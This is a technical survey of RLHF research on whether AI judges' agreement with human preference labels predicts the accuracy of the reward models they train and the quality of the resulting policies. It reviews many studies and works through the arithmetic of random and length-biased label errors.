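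Xu and colleagues then corrected the AI labels using a small number of human labels. They trained a reward model on the AI labels and looked for pairs where it scored the preferred answer little or no higher than the other one, since these labels were the most likely to be wrong. They flipped the most suspicious labels automatically, replaced others with human labels, trained a new reward model on the cleaner data and repeated the process. The final reward model relabeled the whole dataset. With human labels for 7 percent of the summaries, reward model accuracy rose from 78.8 to 89.6 percent and the win rate from 59.2 to 62.3 percent. Starting from GPT-4o mini's labels, the win rate rose to 62.4 percent, so the weaker judge was no longer at a disadvantage. When the same number of human labels went to randomly chosen pairs, the win rate reached only 59.8 percent, or 57.5 percent starting from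 GPT-4o mini's labels.

The corrections mattered more on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4o's labels gave a reward model with 74.7 percent accuracy but a policy that won only 49.2 percent of comparisons with the baseline. After human corrections to 6 percent of the data and relabeling, accuracy rose to 91.8 percent and the win rate to 58.1 percent.

However, Xu and colleagues trained these policies directly on the labeled pairs, using direct preference optimization, rather than with the reward models. The results therefore connect label quality to policy quality without testing the usual intermediate step of a reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluated the answers in place of people. The accuracies also appear to be those of reward models trained on each set of labels, so the paper does not directly show how often GPT-4o itself agreed with the reference labels.

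### Labels from people

Lee and colleagues compared labels from human annotators with AI labels on three tasks. If agreement with human choices determined how useful labels are, the human labels should be hard to beat.

| Task | Judge's agreement | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% | People preferred the AI-label policy 50% of the time |
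| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% | People preferred the AI-label policy 52% of the time |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% | 88% of answers harmless with AI labels, 76% with human labels |

Reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on every task, by up to eight percentage points, but they never produced a significantly better policy. On harmless dialogue, the AI labels produced a clearly better policy. For that task, evaluators rated each answer separately as harmless or harmful, and they rated 64 percent of the SFT baseline's answers harmless.

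The way reward model accuracy is measured may be part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues point out that the held-out preferences come from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model trained on human labels can learn the annotators' habits as well as their good judgment, and both raise its test accuracy. An evaluator who doesn't share those habits will reward only the good judgment. The difference in starting checkpoints for summarization has little effect here, since human labels still led by 4.5 to 6.3 points when the same checkpoint was used for both kinds of labels.

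In *AlpacaFarm*, the policy trained on human labels did better than the one trained on GPT-4 labels, even though GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as an individual human did (65 and 66 percent). The first policy won 55 percent of its comparisons and the second won 50 percent. The difference is only about two standard errors, and the annotators who labeled the training data may also have evaluated the policies, which would favor the one trained on their own preferences.

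Xu and colleagues got better policies by changing human labels. They considered many of the labels in both public datasets to be mistakes, so they trained a reward model on the original labels and flipped every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25 percent of the dialogue labels and 20 percent of the summary labels. The win rate against the baseline rose from 51.0 to 55.7 percent for dialogue and from 59.4 to 60.2 percent for summaries. After flipping, the full set of dialogue labels agreed with the original annotators on 75 percent of pairs, which would be an ordinary agreement rate for a judge.

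Xu and colleagues used the changed labels as the ground truth in all their experiments, but training on partly corrected AI labels gave higher win rates. The partly corrected labels reached 58.1 percent for dialogue and 62.3 percent for summaries, compared with 55.7 and 60.2 percent for the ground-truth labels. At the top of the range, then, agreement with the ground truth stopped predicting the win rate. The researchers attribute this to cleaner training data, because their method leaves out many ambiguous pairs when it trains the reward model that does the relabeling.

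Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the same question in a setting where quality has an exact definition. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run, and scored it with a hand-written reward function. Their synthetic labeler preferred whichever of two short movement clips had the higher total reward. The human label for each pair was the majority choice of 50 crowdworkers. Wherever the two labels disagreed, the human label was wrong according to the reward function they later used to evaluate the policies.

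In the first round of feedback, both sources labeled the same pairs, and the human labels gave better policies on all three tasks. On a scale where 1 is the performance of a policy trained directly on the true reward, the scores were:

- **Standing:** 0.66 with human labels and 0.54 with synthetic labels.
- **Walking:** 0.87 and 0.69.
- **Running:** 1.01 and 0.96.

One possible reason is that people could call two clips equally good, while the synthetic labeler turned even a tiny difference in reward into a full preference. At this stage the walker moved almost at random, so many of those differences were probably meaningless.

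Policies trained with human and synthetic labels performed about equally well until the last of ten feedback rounds. After that, those trained with synthetic labels averaged 0.96 on standing and 0.91 on walking, compared with 0.61 and 0.80 for those trained with human labels. Metcalf and colleagues think that people had trouble telling clips apart once the walker was moving well. Across tasks, agreement predicted the final gap only loosely. People and the synthetic labeler agreed least often on standing, which had the largest gap. But they agreed most often on walking, which had a larger gap than running.

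Metcalf and colleagues concluded that policies can perform similarly even when the labels they were trained on don't agree closely. They also found that training only on pairs with high agreement among the crowdworkers did not meaningfully improve the policies. The experiment used no language models and only 1,000 labeled pairs per policy. After the first round, each policy also generated its own clips, so the two sources no longer labeled the same data. The experiment shows that agreement can fail to predict policy quality even when that quality is known exactly, but not how often this happens with language model judges.

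### Preferred answers and correct answers

Most of these studies judged a policy only by how often evaluators preferred its answers. Li and colleagues also measured how often the answers were satisfactory, and the two measures gave different results. They trained two policies from the same 13-billion-parameter model, one on GPT-3.5-turbo's original labels and the other on the labels they had improved by checking final answers. Evaluators compared the policies' answers to 240 Chinese prompts with those of the SFT baseline, and marked each answer as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and actually helpful.

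| Policy | Agreement of its labels | Win rate against SFT baseline | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | not applicable | 50% | 62.9% |
| Original labels | 58.6% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Improved labels | 68.4% | 56.9% | 65.0% |

Increasing agreement by ten points did not improve the win rate. It did raise the number of satisfactory answers from 140 to 156 of 240, compared with 151 for the baseline. With so few prompts, a difference of 16 answers is only suggestive.

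Two of the prompts show how a policy can win more comparisons with fewer satisfactory answers. One asks for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15 percent tip. The baseline and both trained policies correctly answered $28.75, but the trained policies also showed the calculation, and evaluators preferred their answers. The other prompt asks for the next line of a classical poem. The policy trained on the original labels added a long explanation that was partly wrong, and evaluators marked its answer unsatisfactory. Li and colleagues found that this policy mostly won by improving the style of answers that were already satisfactory, while its extra detail introduced new errors in other answers.

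Standard tests of knowledge, coding and math showed a larger difference. After 360 training steps, the average score had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 with the original labels and was still 47.3 with the improved ones. Both policies declined with further training.

The policies did not always improve on the tasks where the labels had improved. Checking final answers had greatly raised agreement on both multiple-choice questions and math. The model trained on the original labels gave satisfactory answers to 55 percent of the multiple-choice questions, and the model trained on the improved labels to 75 percent, but all three models gave satisfactory answers to 25 percent of the math prompts. These percentages come from a human evaluation with only 20 prompts per category, so a single answer changes the result by five percentage points. On a separate set of school math problems, the model trained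 on the original labels improved somewhat during training, while the model trained on the improved labels did not.

Li and colleagues' tests of their reward models would not have revealed the difference. They tested each model on held-out labels from its own protocol, and the accuracies were almost the same, at 85.0 and 85.7 percent. A high score on this test means the reward model has learned to imitate the judge, whether or not the judge is right.

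The two policies differed in more than their labels, because the second also trained on 1,000 additional harmful prompts. When Li and colleagues left those prompts out, the best average test score was slightly higher, so they probably don't explain why the improved labels did better on those tests. The researchers did not repeat the human evaluation without the extra prompts. Results also depended on when training stopped. With the original labels, the share of satisfactory answers was 62.5 percent early in training, 58.3 percent in the middle and 54.6 percent late. That range is wider than the difference between the two protocols, even though the labels, and therefore their agreement, stayed the same.

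### Screening, ranking and forecasting

The results give some support for screening out bad protocols by agreement. The noisy labels in *AlpacaFarm*, with about 57.5 percent agreement, produced a policy no better than the baseline. Li and colleagues' original multiple-choice labels were no better than chance, and the share of satisfactory answers to such questions fell from 60 to 55 percent after training. But a strict cutoff would also have removed useful labels. Lee and colleagues' small judge had only 62.7 percent agreement, yet the policy trained using its labels beat the baseline 68 percent of the time. Passing the screen also doesn't guarantee an improvement. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, GPT-4o's labels produced a reward model that was right on three quarters of pairs, but the resulting policy did not improve on the baseline.

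In most comparisons between AI labeling protocols, the protocol with higher agreement gave the better reward model or policy. Xu and colleagues ran the longest series, with seven sets of labels for the summaries, and win rates broadly rose with label accuracy except for the fully human labels. Dubois and colleagues' result with noisy labels also supports ranking protocols by agreement, but they added random errors on purpose, whereas two real judges usually differ in the kinds of mistakes they make as well as in the number. Li and colleagues' experiment supports ranking by agreement if the goal is satisfactory answers, but not if the goal is a higher win rate.

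The evidence is thinnest for the small differences in agreement that developers most often see. The only direct comparison of protocols about two points apart is between Lee and colleagues' two prompts, with one training run for each. Their other results show that agreement could easily fail to predict which policy is better, even when the gap is larger. The plain prompt had 13 points more agreement than the small judge, but its policy had a lower win rate against the baseline (63 percent compared with 68). These win rates come from separate comparisons and are equal after length correction, so they don't prove that the small judge was better, but they make it hard to argue that the extra 13 points helped much.

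For forecasting, dividing the change in win rate by the change in agreement gives a rough exchange rate for each comparison.

| Comparison | Difference in agreement | Difference in win rate | Win-rate points per point of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, plain and detailed prompt | 1.9 | +4 | 2.1 |
| Lee and colleagues, small and large judge | 15.3 | +3 | 0.2 |
| Dubois and colleagues, noisy pool and GPT-4 | about 7.5 | +7 | 0.9 |
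| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 5.6 (reward model accuracy) | +2.8 | 0.5 |
| Li and colleagues, original and improved labels | 9.8 | −1.3 | −0.1 |

Some variation is expected because the studies used different tasks, opponents and evaluators. But the first two rates differ by a factor of ten, even though they come from the same task, baseline and research team. A developer who paid to replace a summarization judge at 76 percent agreement with one at 78 percent would expect a gain of about four points based on the first row, but less than half a point based on the second.

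## Why can judges with similar agreement produce different reward models?

An agreement score measures how often a judge makes mistakes, but the harm those mistakes do to a reward model also depends on whether they follow a pattern. Given enough labels, a reward model can average out random mistakes. But if the judge consistently errs in favor of a feature of the answers, such as length, the reward model learns to score that feature.

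### What random errors do to the labels

Suppose a careful labeler would prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $p$, and a judge gives the same labels except that it flips a share $e$ of them at random. The judge's label favors answer 1 either because the careful labeler favored it and no flip occurred, or because the careful labeler favored answer 2 and a flip did occur. The probability of a label for answer 1 is therefore

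$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $e$ is below 0.5, $p'$ is on the same side of 0.5 as $p$, so the better answer still gets most of the labels. At $e = 0.5$ the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the worse answer gets most of them.

The flips weaken the preference. With $e = 0.2$, a preference of 0.90 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.55 becomes 0.53. The Bradley–Terry model turns a preference probability $p$ into a score gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the clear pair's gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 and the close pair's from 0.20 to 0.12. No gap can exceed 1.39, because the judge gets even the most obvious pairs wrong a fifth of the time.

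When a judge flips a fraction $e$ of the labels, the preference looks weaker and takes more labels to detect. For close pairs, the number needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 1.6 at 10 percent flips, 2.8 at 20 percent, 6.3 at 30 percent and 25 at 40 percent. If the real preference is 0.55, it takes about 400 labels to put the better answer's share two standard errors above one half, and about 1,100 if the judge flips 20 percent of them. For a preference of 0.90, the number grows by a larger factor but stays small, rising from about 2 to about 13. Developers seldom label the same pair many times, so these labels come from many similar pairs. By this arithmetic, the 10,000 noisy labels in *AlpacaFarm*, a quarter of them flipped, were worth about 2,500 clean labels on close pairs.

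### Two judges compared

A judge with higher agreement can train a worse reward model, as the following example shows. One answer in each pair is better, and the human labels in the test set always identify it. The difference in quality is clear in 70 percent of pairs and small in the other 30 percent.

- **Judge A** makes random mistakes on 20 percent of pairs, whether they are clear or close. Its agreement is 80 percent.
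- **Judge B** is right on every clear pair and picks the longer answer in every close pair. The longer answer is better in half of the close pairs, so its agreement is 70 + 15 = 85 percent.

With enough labels, Judge A's reward model ranks every pair correctly, because the better answer gets 80 percent of the labels in every kind of pair. Judge B's reward model learns to score quality plus a small bonus for length. The bonus is too small to change the result for a clear pair but large enough to decide a close one, so this reward model is right on 85 percent of test pairs, the same as the judge. A developer who ranks judges by agreement would choose Judge B and get the less accurate reward model.

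The difference grows if the policy's answers are closer in quality than those in the test set. If 80 percent of the policy's pairs are close, Judge B's reward model is right on 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 60 percent of all pairs, while Judge A's is still right on all of them.

A few labels can be enough. If the reward model takes a majority vote over the labels of several similar pairs, the vote using Judge A's labels is right 80 percent of the time with one label, 90 percent with three, and 94 percent with five. With Judge B's labels, the vote stays at 85 percent however many there are, because Judge B makes the same choice each time. Judge B's labels are better only when the dataset is so small that the reward model can hardly average.

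The result assumes that Judge A's mistakes are unrelated to anything in the answers, and that the reward model averages them out and can recognize quality in close pairs. A large model can memorize the mistakes instead if it sees the same pairs many times. The weakened probabilities also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The fitted scores still put the answers in the right order if every answer faces the same opponents equally often, but an uneven set of comparisons could change that order.

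The accuracy of judge B's reward model depends on how length relates to quality in the policy's answers. The model is right on 76 percent of all pairs if the longer answer is better in 70 percent of the close pairs, but on only 44 percent if the longer answer is better in 30 percent of them. A mistake on any single close pair in the example does little harm, since the two answers are almost equally good. But the length bonus also applies to answers much longer than those in the test set, and a policy may start to write such answers during training.

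Even two judges that fail on the same pairs can produce different reward models. Suppose Judge C is right on every clear pair, like Judge B, but picks whichever answer comes first when a pair is close. If the developer shuffles the answers, Judge C also has 85 percent agreement. Its position bias is consistent, but the reward model never sees the order, so shuffling makes the labels for close pairs effectively random. Those labels teach the reward model nothing about length, and it may still rank close pairs correctly by applying what it learned from the clear ones.

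### Tests with random flips

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested the effect of random labeling errors by flipping labels in four public datasets and training reward models on the result. The experiments used four language models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The paper reports that flips had little effect on the reward models until they reached 30 to 40 percent of the labels, both on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models.

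Their detailed figures show a larger effect than that summary suggests. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy. If a reward model trained on clean labels is right on 70 percent of pairs, random guessing would match 71 percent of its accuracy. Keeping 95 percent would leave the model right on 66.5 percent of pairs, a modest loss, but keeping 79 percent would leave it right on about 55 percent, with roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing gone.

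The 79 percent figure comes from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The chat version of the same model kept 93 percent, perhaps because Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset. Most of the other combinations kept more than 90 percent.

As the formula predicts, the reward models' probabilities moved toward 0.5 as the flips increased. Shen and colleagues explain that accuracy held up because the flips lowered the models' confidence but rarely changed which response they scored higher. The flips also improved calibration, which measures how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. On one dataset, flipping 30 percent of the labels cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Good calibration is not evidence of good labels, however, because a model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would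 have no calibration error by this measure.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied accuracy and score gaps separately. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) reward models on all 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs, with up to half of the labels flipped. Flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. With 30 percent flipped, DeBERTa was still right on more than 61 percent of held-out pairs, and it fell to chance only at 50 percent.

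The score gaps shrank at much lower flip rates. Wu estimates that the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers halved when 16 percent of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33 percent for Gemma. The formula predicts that gaps halve at 25 percent for close pairs and earlier for clear ones. DeBERTa fits that prediction, but Gemma kept larger gaps than the formula allows for a fully trained model, so the formula is only a rough guide to gap size.

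Individual verdicts also changed more than overall accuracy did. The reward model trained with 10 percent of labels flipped gave a different verdict from the one trained on clean labels on 11 percent of test pairs. Its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower, so about 6 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right. Two training runs on identical labels would also differ on some pairs, so the flips probably did not cause all of these changes.

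The correlation between an answer's length and its reward also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10 or 20 percent of labels flipped and 0.29 with 30 percent. With 50 percent flipped, it fell to 0.15. Wu describes a rise to 0.39 at 50 percent, but that figure is a rank correlation and isn't directly comparable with the others.

The increase up to 30 percent is a problem for the simplest version of the Judge A argument, because the flips were unrelated to length. A likely explanation is that length is easy to learn from a weak signal, while learning real quality takes many more labels. Random label errors can therefore cause systematic errors in the reward model if there isn't enough data to offset them.

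Wu then ran a best-of-n test with 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, using clean and corrupted labels as in the DeBERTa and Gemma experiments. Reward models trained on flipped labels chose the answers, and the one trained on the original labels scored those choices. The gains shrank as more labels were flipped, and at 50 percent the chosen answers were no better than random ones, although the scores that the selecting models gave their choices kept rising with the number of answers available. The evaluating model was trained on the same dataset and scored longer answers somewhat higher, so the test measures how far the choices departed from that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

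### Tests with errors that follow a pattern

Wu also kept the share of flipped labels at 30 percent while varying which pairs were flipped. Flipping the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. DeBERTa's preferences differed from the clean model's on 40 percent of test pairs when the flips affected close pairs, 23 percent when they affected clear pairs, and 20 percent when they were random. All three sets of labels agree with the original labels on 70 percent of pairs, so an agreement score could not distinguish them.

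The formula explains part of this result. Random flips leave a 70 percent majority for the original choice in every group of pairs. Targeted flips make every label in one group wrong, so $e$ is 1 for that group and more data only reinforces the mistake. But this is equally true for clear and close pairs, so the formula doesn't explain why flipping the close pairs did so much more damage.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF after flipping labels either at random or according to answer length. The length-dependent flips made the labels increasingly favor shorter answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods: Dr.DPO, an existing variant designed for noisy labels, and GAPO, which they propose. There was no separate reward model, but the trained policy's probabilities imply a reward for each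 answer. The table shows how often that implicit reward was higher for the preferred answer.

| Method | Which labels were flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO | By length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr.DPO | Random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr.DPO | By length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
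| GAPO | Random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO | By length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

Flipping 10 percent of labels lowered DPO's accuracy by one point when the flips were random and by 11.6 points when they depended on length, although both sets of labels agreed with the originals 90 percent of the time. The individual figures are noisy, since DPO did slightly better with 20 percent length-dependent flips than with 10, but length-dependent flips did more damage than random ones for every method at every flip rate.

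The training method mattered too. With 20 percent of labels flipped in a length-dependent way, Dr.DPO fell below chance, while GAPO was still right on 58 percent of pairs. Methods of this kind reduce the influence of labels that look unreliable. When enough errors share the same bias, correct labels may look unreliable instead, which could explain why Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO.

This experiment tested a bias toward shorter answers, which limits what it implies about real judges, since they more often favor longer ones. Wu's clean reward models already scored longer answers slightly higher, a tendency that a bias toward shorter answers works against and a bias toward longer ones would reinforce. A judge's preference for longer answers could therefore affect accuracy less and still leave the reward model with a strong length bias.

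In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite. Random noise did a lot of harm, but what they call "systematic shift noise" did almost none. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compare two answers on a seven-point scale from −3 (the second is much better) to +3 (the first is much better), with 0 meaning the two are about equal. Their reward model learns the score gaps that separate one rating from the next.

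Shift noise moved a rating one step up or down with equal probability. Random noise replaced it with any of the seven ratings. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Share of ratings changed | Shift noise | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

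The dip to 80.8 percent and the recovery to 84.6 suggest that differences of three or four points may be due to chance.

Shift noise is mild because it never reverses a preference. A rating of +1 becomes either 0 or +2, and a rating of +3 stays at +3 or drops to +2. At most, the noise turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. Random replacement does reverse preferences. For a pair with a stated preference, three of the seven possible ratings favor the other answer, so replacing a quarter of the ratings reverses about 11 percent of preferences, and replacing three quarters reverses about 32 percent. Measured by the share of preferences reversed, the gradual decline in the right-hand column resembles what Shen and colleagues found with random flips.

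Shift noise also moves ratings up or down at random. The moves cancel out on average, except at the ends of the scale, and don't depend on what the answers contain. Afsharrad and colleagues say the learned gaps between ratings absorb the noise. Those gaps are the same for every pair, so they can adjust to a general habit of giving extreme or moderate ratings, but they can't correct a length bias, which would raise the first answer's rating when that answer is longer and lower it when it is shorter. The reward model can reproduce that pattern only by giving longer answers higher scores. Shift noise is a mild form of Judge A's problem.

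### Errors in public preference data

These experiments add errors to labels that already contain some. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many errors were already there using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Share of labels flagged |
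|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The flagged shares are not error rates, because the program could flag a label that was correct for the pair. For HH-RLHF, Pan and colleagues count 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, which implies that they checked answers one at a time. The better of two poor answers would count as preferred, but a model that saw it alone could reasonably predict that it was not.

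A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that the labels are accurate either. If a judge makes the same mistake consistently, a model trained on its labels learns to predict that mistake and doesn't flag it. In the earlier example, a program that worked on pairs could flag many of Judge A's errors and none of Judge B's. The 6.1 percent share for UltraFeedback may mean that its labels are mostly right, or only that they are consistent.

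Other evidence also indicates that many HH-RLHF labels are doubtful. When Wu asked 50 online participants to choose between answers from the dataset, their choices matched its labels only 56 percent of the time. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged the gap between the two answers' scores for each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average favored the answer the human label had rejected, even though the models had trained on that label.

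If a quarter of the original labels were wrong at random, adding flips would do more damage than the flip rate suggests. Two independent sources of error combine as

$$1 - 2e_{\text{total}} = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

If 25 percent of the original labels are wrong and 30 percent of all labels are then flipped, the right side is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so 40 percent of the labels end up wrong. If only 6 percent were wrong originally, about 32 percent would end up wrong. This fits Shen and colleagues' observation that predicted probabilities collapsed toward 0.5 faster on HH-RLHF than on some other datasets, which they also attribute to noise already in the labels. Errors in the held-out labels also make the measured loss in accuracy smaller than the real one. If a quarter of those labels are wrong at random, a real loss of 1.8 points would appear as the 0.9 points that Wu measured.

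However, the doubtful labels in HH-RLHF are spread unevenly. Wang and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by how strongly the ten reward models supported the human label, then had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the strongest support, 54.4 percent of those with a score gap near zero, and 16.4 percent of the 500 with the strongest opposition. GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias, so some of the human labels they contradict may be right. But their agreement makes it unlikely that most of the disputed labels are close calls.

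Wang and colleagues divided the training data into tenths by the amount of support for the human label, then trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two tenths with the least support did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two performed at about chance level. The models trained on the remaining tenths did much better. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful training data.

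The improvement from flipping the lowest-ranked labels is hard to reconcile with Wu's finding that flipping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly ruins a reward model. Both studies used HH-RLHF and sorted pairs by score gaps. The difference may come from how they treated pairs where the reward model contradicts the label. If a ranking puts those pairs at the bottom, flipping them corrects many errors. If it uses only the size of the gap, regardless of which answer scored higher, the bottom contains pairs with nearly equal scores, and flipping them adds errors. Repeating both experiments with the same ranking would show whether this explains the difference.

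Which labels a judge contradicts on HH-RLHF matters a lot. Suppose two judges each agree with the human label on 85 percent of pairs. One disagrees only where the ten reward models and GPT-4 also reject the label, and the other only where they strongly support it. The first judge probably corrects many human mistakes, much as Xu and colleagues did when they improved a policy by flipping a quarter of the dialogue labels. The second mislabels some of the clearest pairs in the dataset.

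## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

A developer who relies on a judge's agreement score also assumes that a more accurate reward model gives a better policy. In Lee and colleagues' summarization study, however, the better of the two policies came from the less accurate reward model. Experiments with many more reward models suggest that accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well. In reinforcement learning, accuracy is useful for ruling out reward models bad enough to ruin a policy, but much less useful for choosing among the rest.

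### Early experiments

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human evaluation by treating one reward model's judgments as correct. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then served as the reference for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They measured a model's accuracy by how often it ranked RewardBench's answer pairs the same way as the reference.

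They then optimized policies for each reward model, using best-of-n and PPO without a penalty on distance from the starting model. They scored each policy by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a policy optimized for the reference itself gains 2 points on the reference's scale, and one optimized for an imperfect reward model gains 1.5, the second policy scores 0.75.

The correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, which seems harsh for correlations of that size, but they also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Another of their measures, which is closer to a developer's choice, averages 1 divided by the rank of the policy from the most accurate reward model. It would be 1 if that policy were always the best and 0.5 if it were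 always second. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for picking one of the nine models at random.

This design should have made it easier to predict policy quality from accuracy, because the ten reward models differed in how many random errors their training labels contained, and none was trained on labels from a judge with a systematic bias.

Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy would relate to policy quality in the simplest case, where a reward is the answer's true quality plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. The share of a gain in reward that is also a gain in quality is then

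$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of true quality and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. They computed the link to accuracy numerically, but their integral also has an exact solution:

$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

If a reward model's accuracy determined how much of any gain in reward was a real improvement in the policy, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know. In this hypothetical case, about a fifth of the gain would be real at 65 percent accuracy, half at 75 percent, and about four fifths at 85 percent.

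The best-of-n experiments did not fit this pattern. When the reference was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the true score hardly fell even under strong optimization. But when the reference was a model trained with 15 percent of labels flipped, the true score eventually fell for nearly all of the imperfect models, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The models' errors evidently depended on the answers, even though Wen and colleagues had flipped the labels at random.

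Testing reward models on the policy's own answers made little difference to how well their accuracy predicted policy results. The rank correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, and the one with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers in each test pair mattered more. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when each pair had a very good answer and a middling one, and best-of-n results best when each pair had a middling answer and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the policy more than best-of-n does, so the policy soon writes mostly good answers and the reward model has to tell those apart. Matching the subject of the prompts helped only with best-of-n. Accuracy on math prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, but only about 0.15 with PPO results.

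Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead of a synthetic reference. Nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores each scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer was paired, as the preferred one, with another of the 16 as the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena alongside three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model wrote which answer.

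The best policy scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the model before training. On Chatbot Arena's Elo-style scale, a 38-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 55 percent. Four of the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training apparently didn't improve them, although all nine reward models had done well on RewardBench, the standard benchmark. Among these nine, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies.

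Frick and colleagues had more success with a new test based on 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Of the measures they tried, a reward model's accuracy on these votes best predicted the policies' results, with a reported correlation of 0.77. This is encouraging for using judge–human agreement as a predictor, because it is measured in nearly the same way.

But the result depends heavily on two reward models. The correlation between overall accuracy on the votes and the policies' Arena scores, calculated from the published scores, is 0.71. The two Athene models, which several of the paper's authors had helped to build, ranked first and second on both measures, and among the other seven models the correlation is only 0.28. A baseline that favors longer answers matched 59.8 percent of the votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models did. One of those three, OffsetBias, still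 produced the fourth-best policy.

### The same reward models in best-of-n and PPO

Frick and colleagues' experiment is closer to best-of-n than to PPO, because DPO uses a reward model only once, to choose the training pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-n and PPO directly. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. In most categories, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25 percent.

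For best-of-n, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard test sets. They then used 113 reward models to choose among the answers. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the test results. They deliberately used a fairly weak model because stronger models were right so often that the choice of reward model made less difference. A developer whose policy is already good at a task may therefore find a reward model's accuracy less useful.

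For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine test sets. It scored 54.1 before training. The results depended on how each reward model had been built:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, ordinary labels | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
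| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
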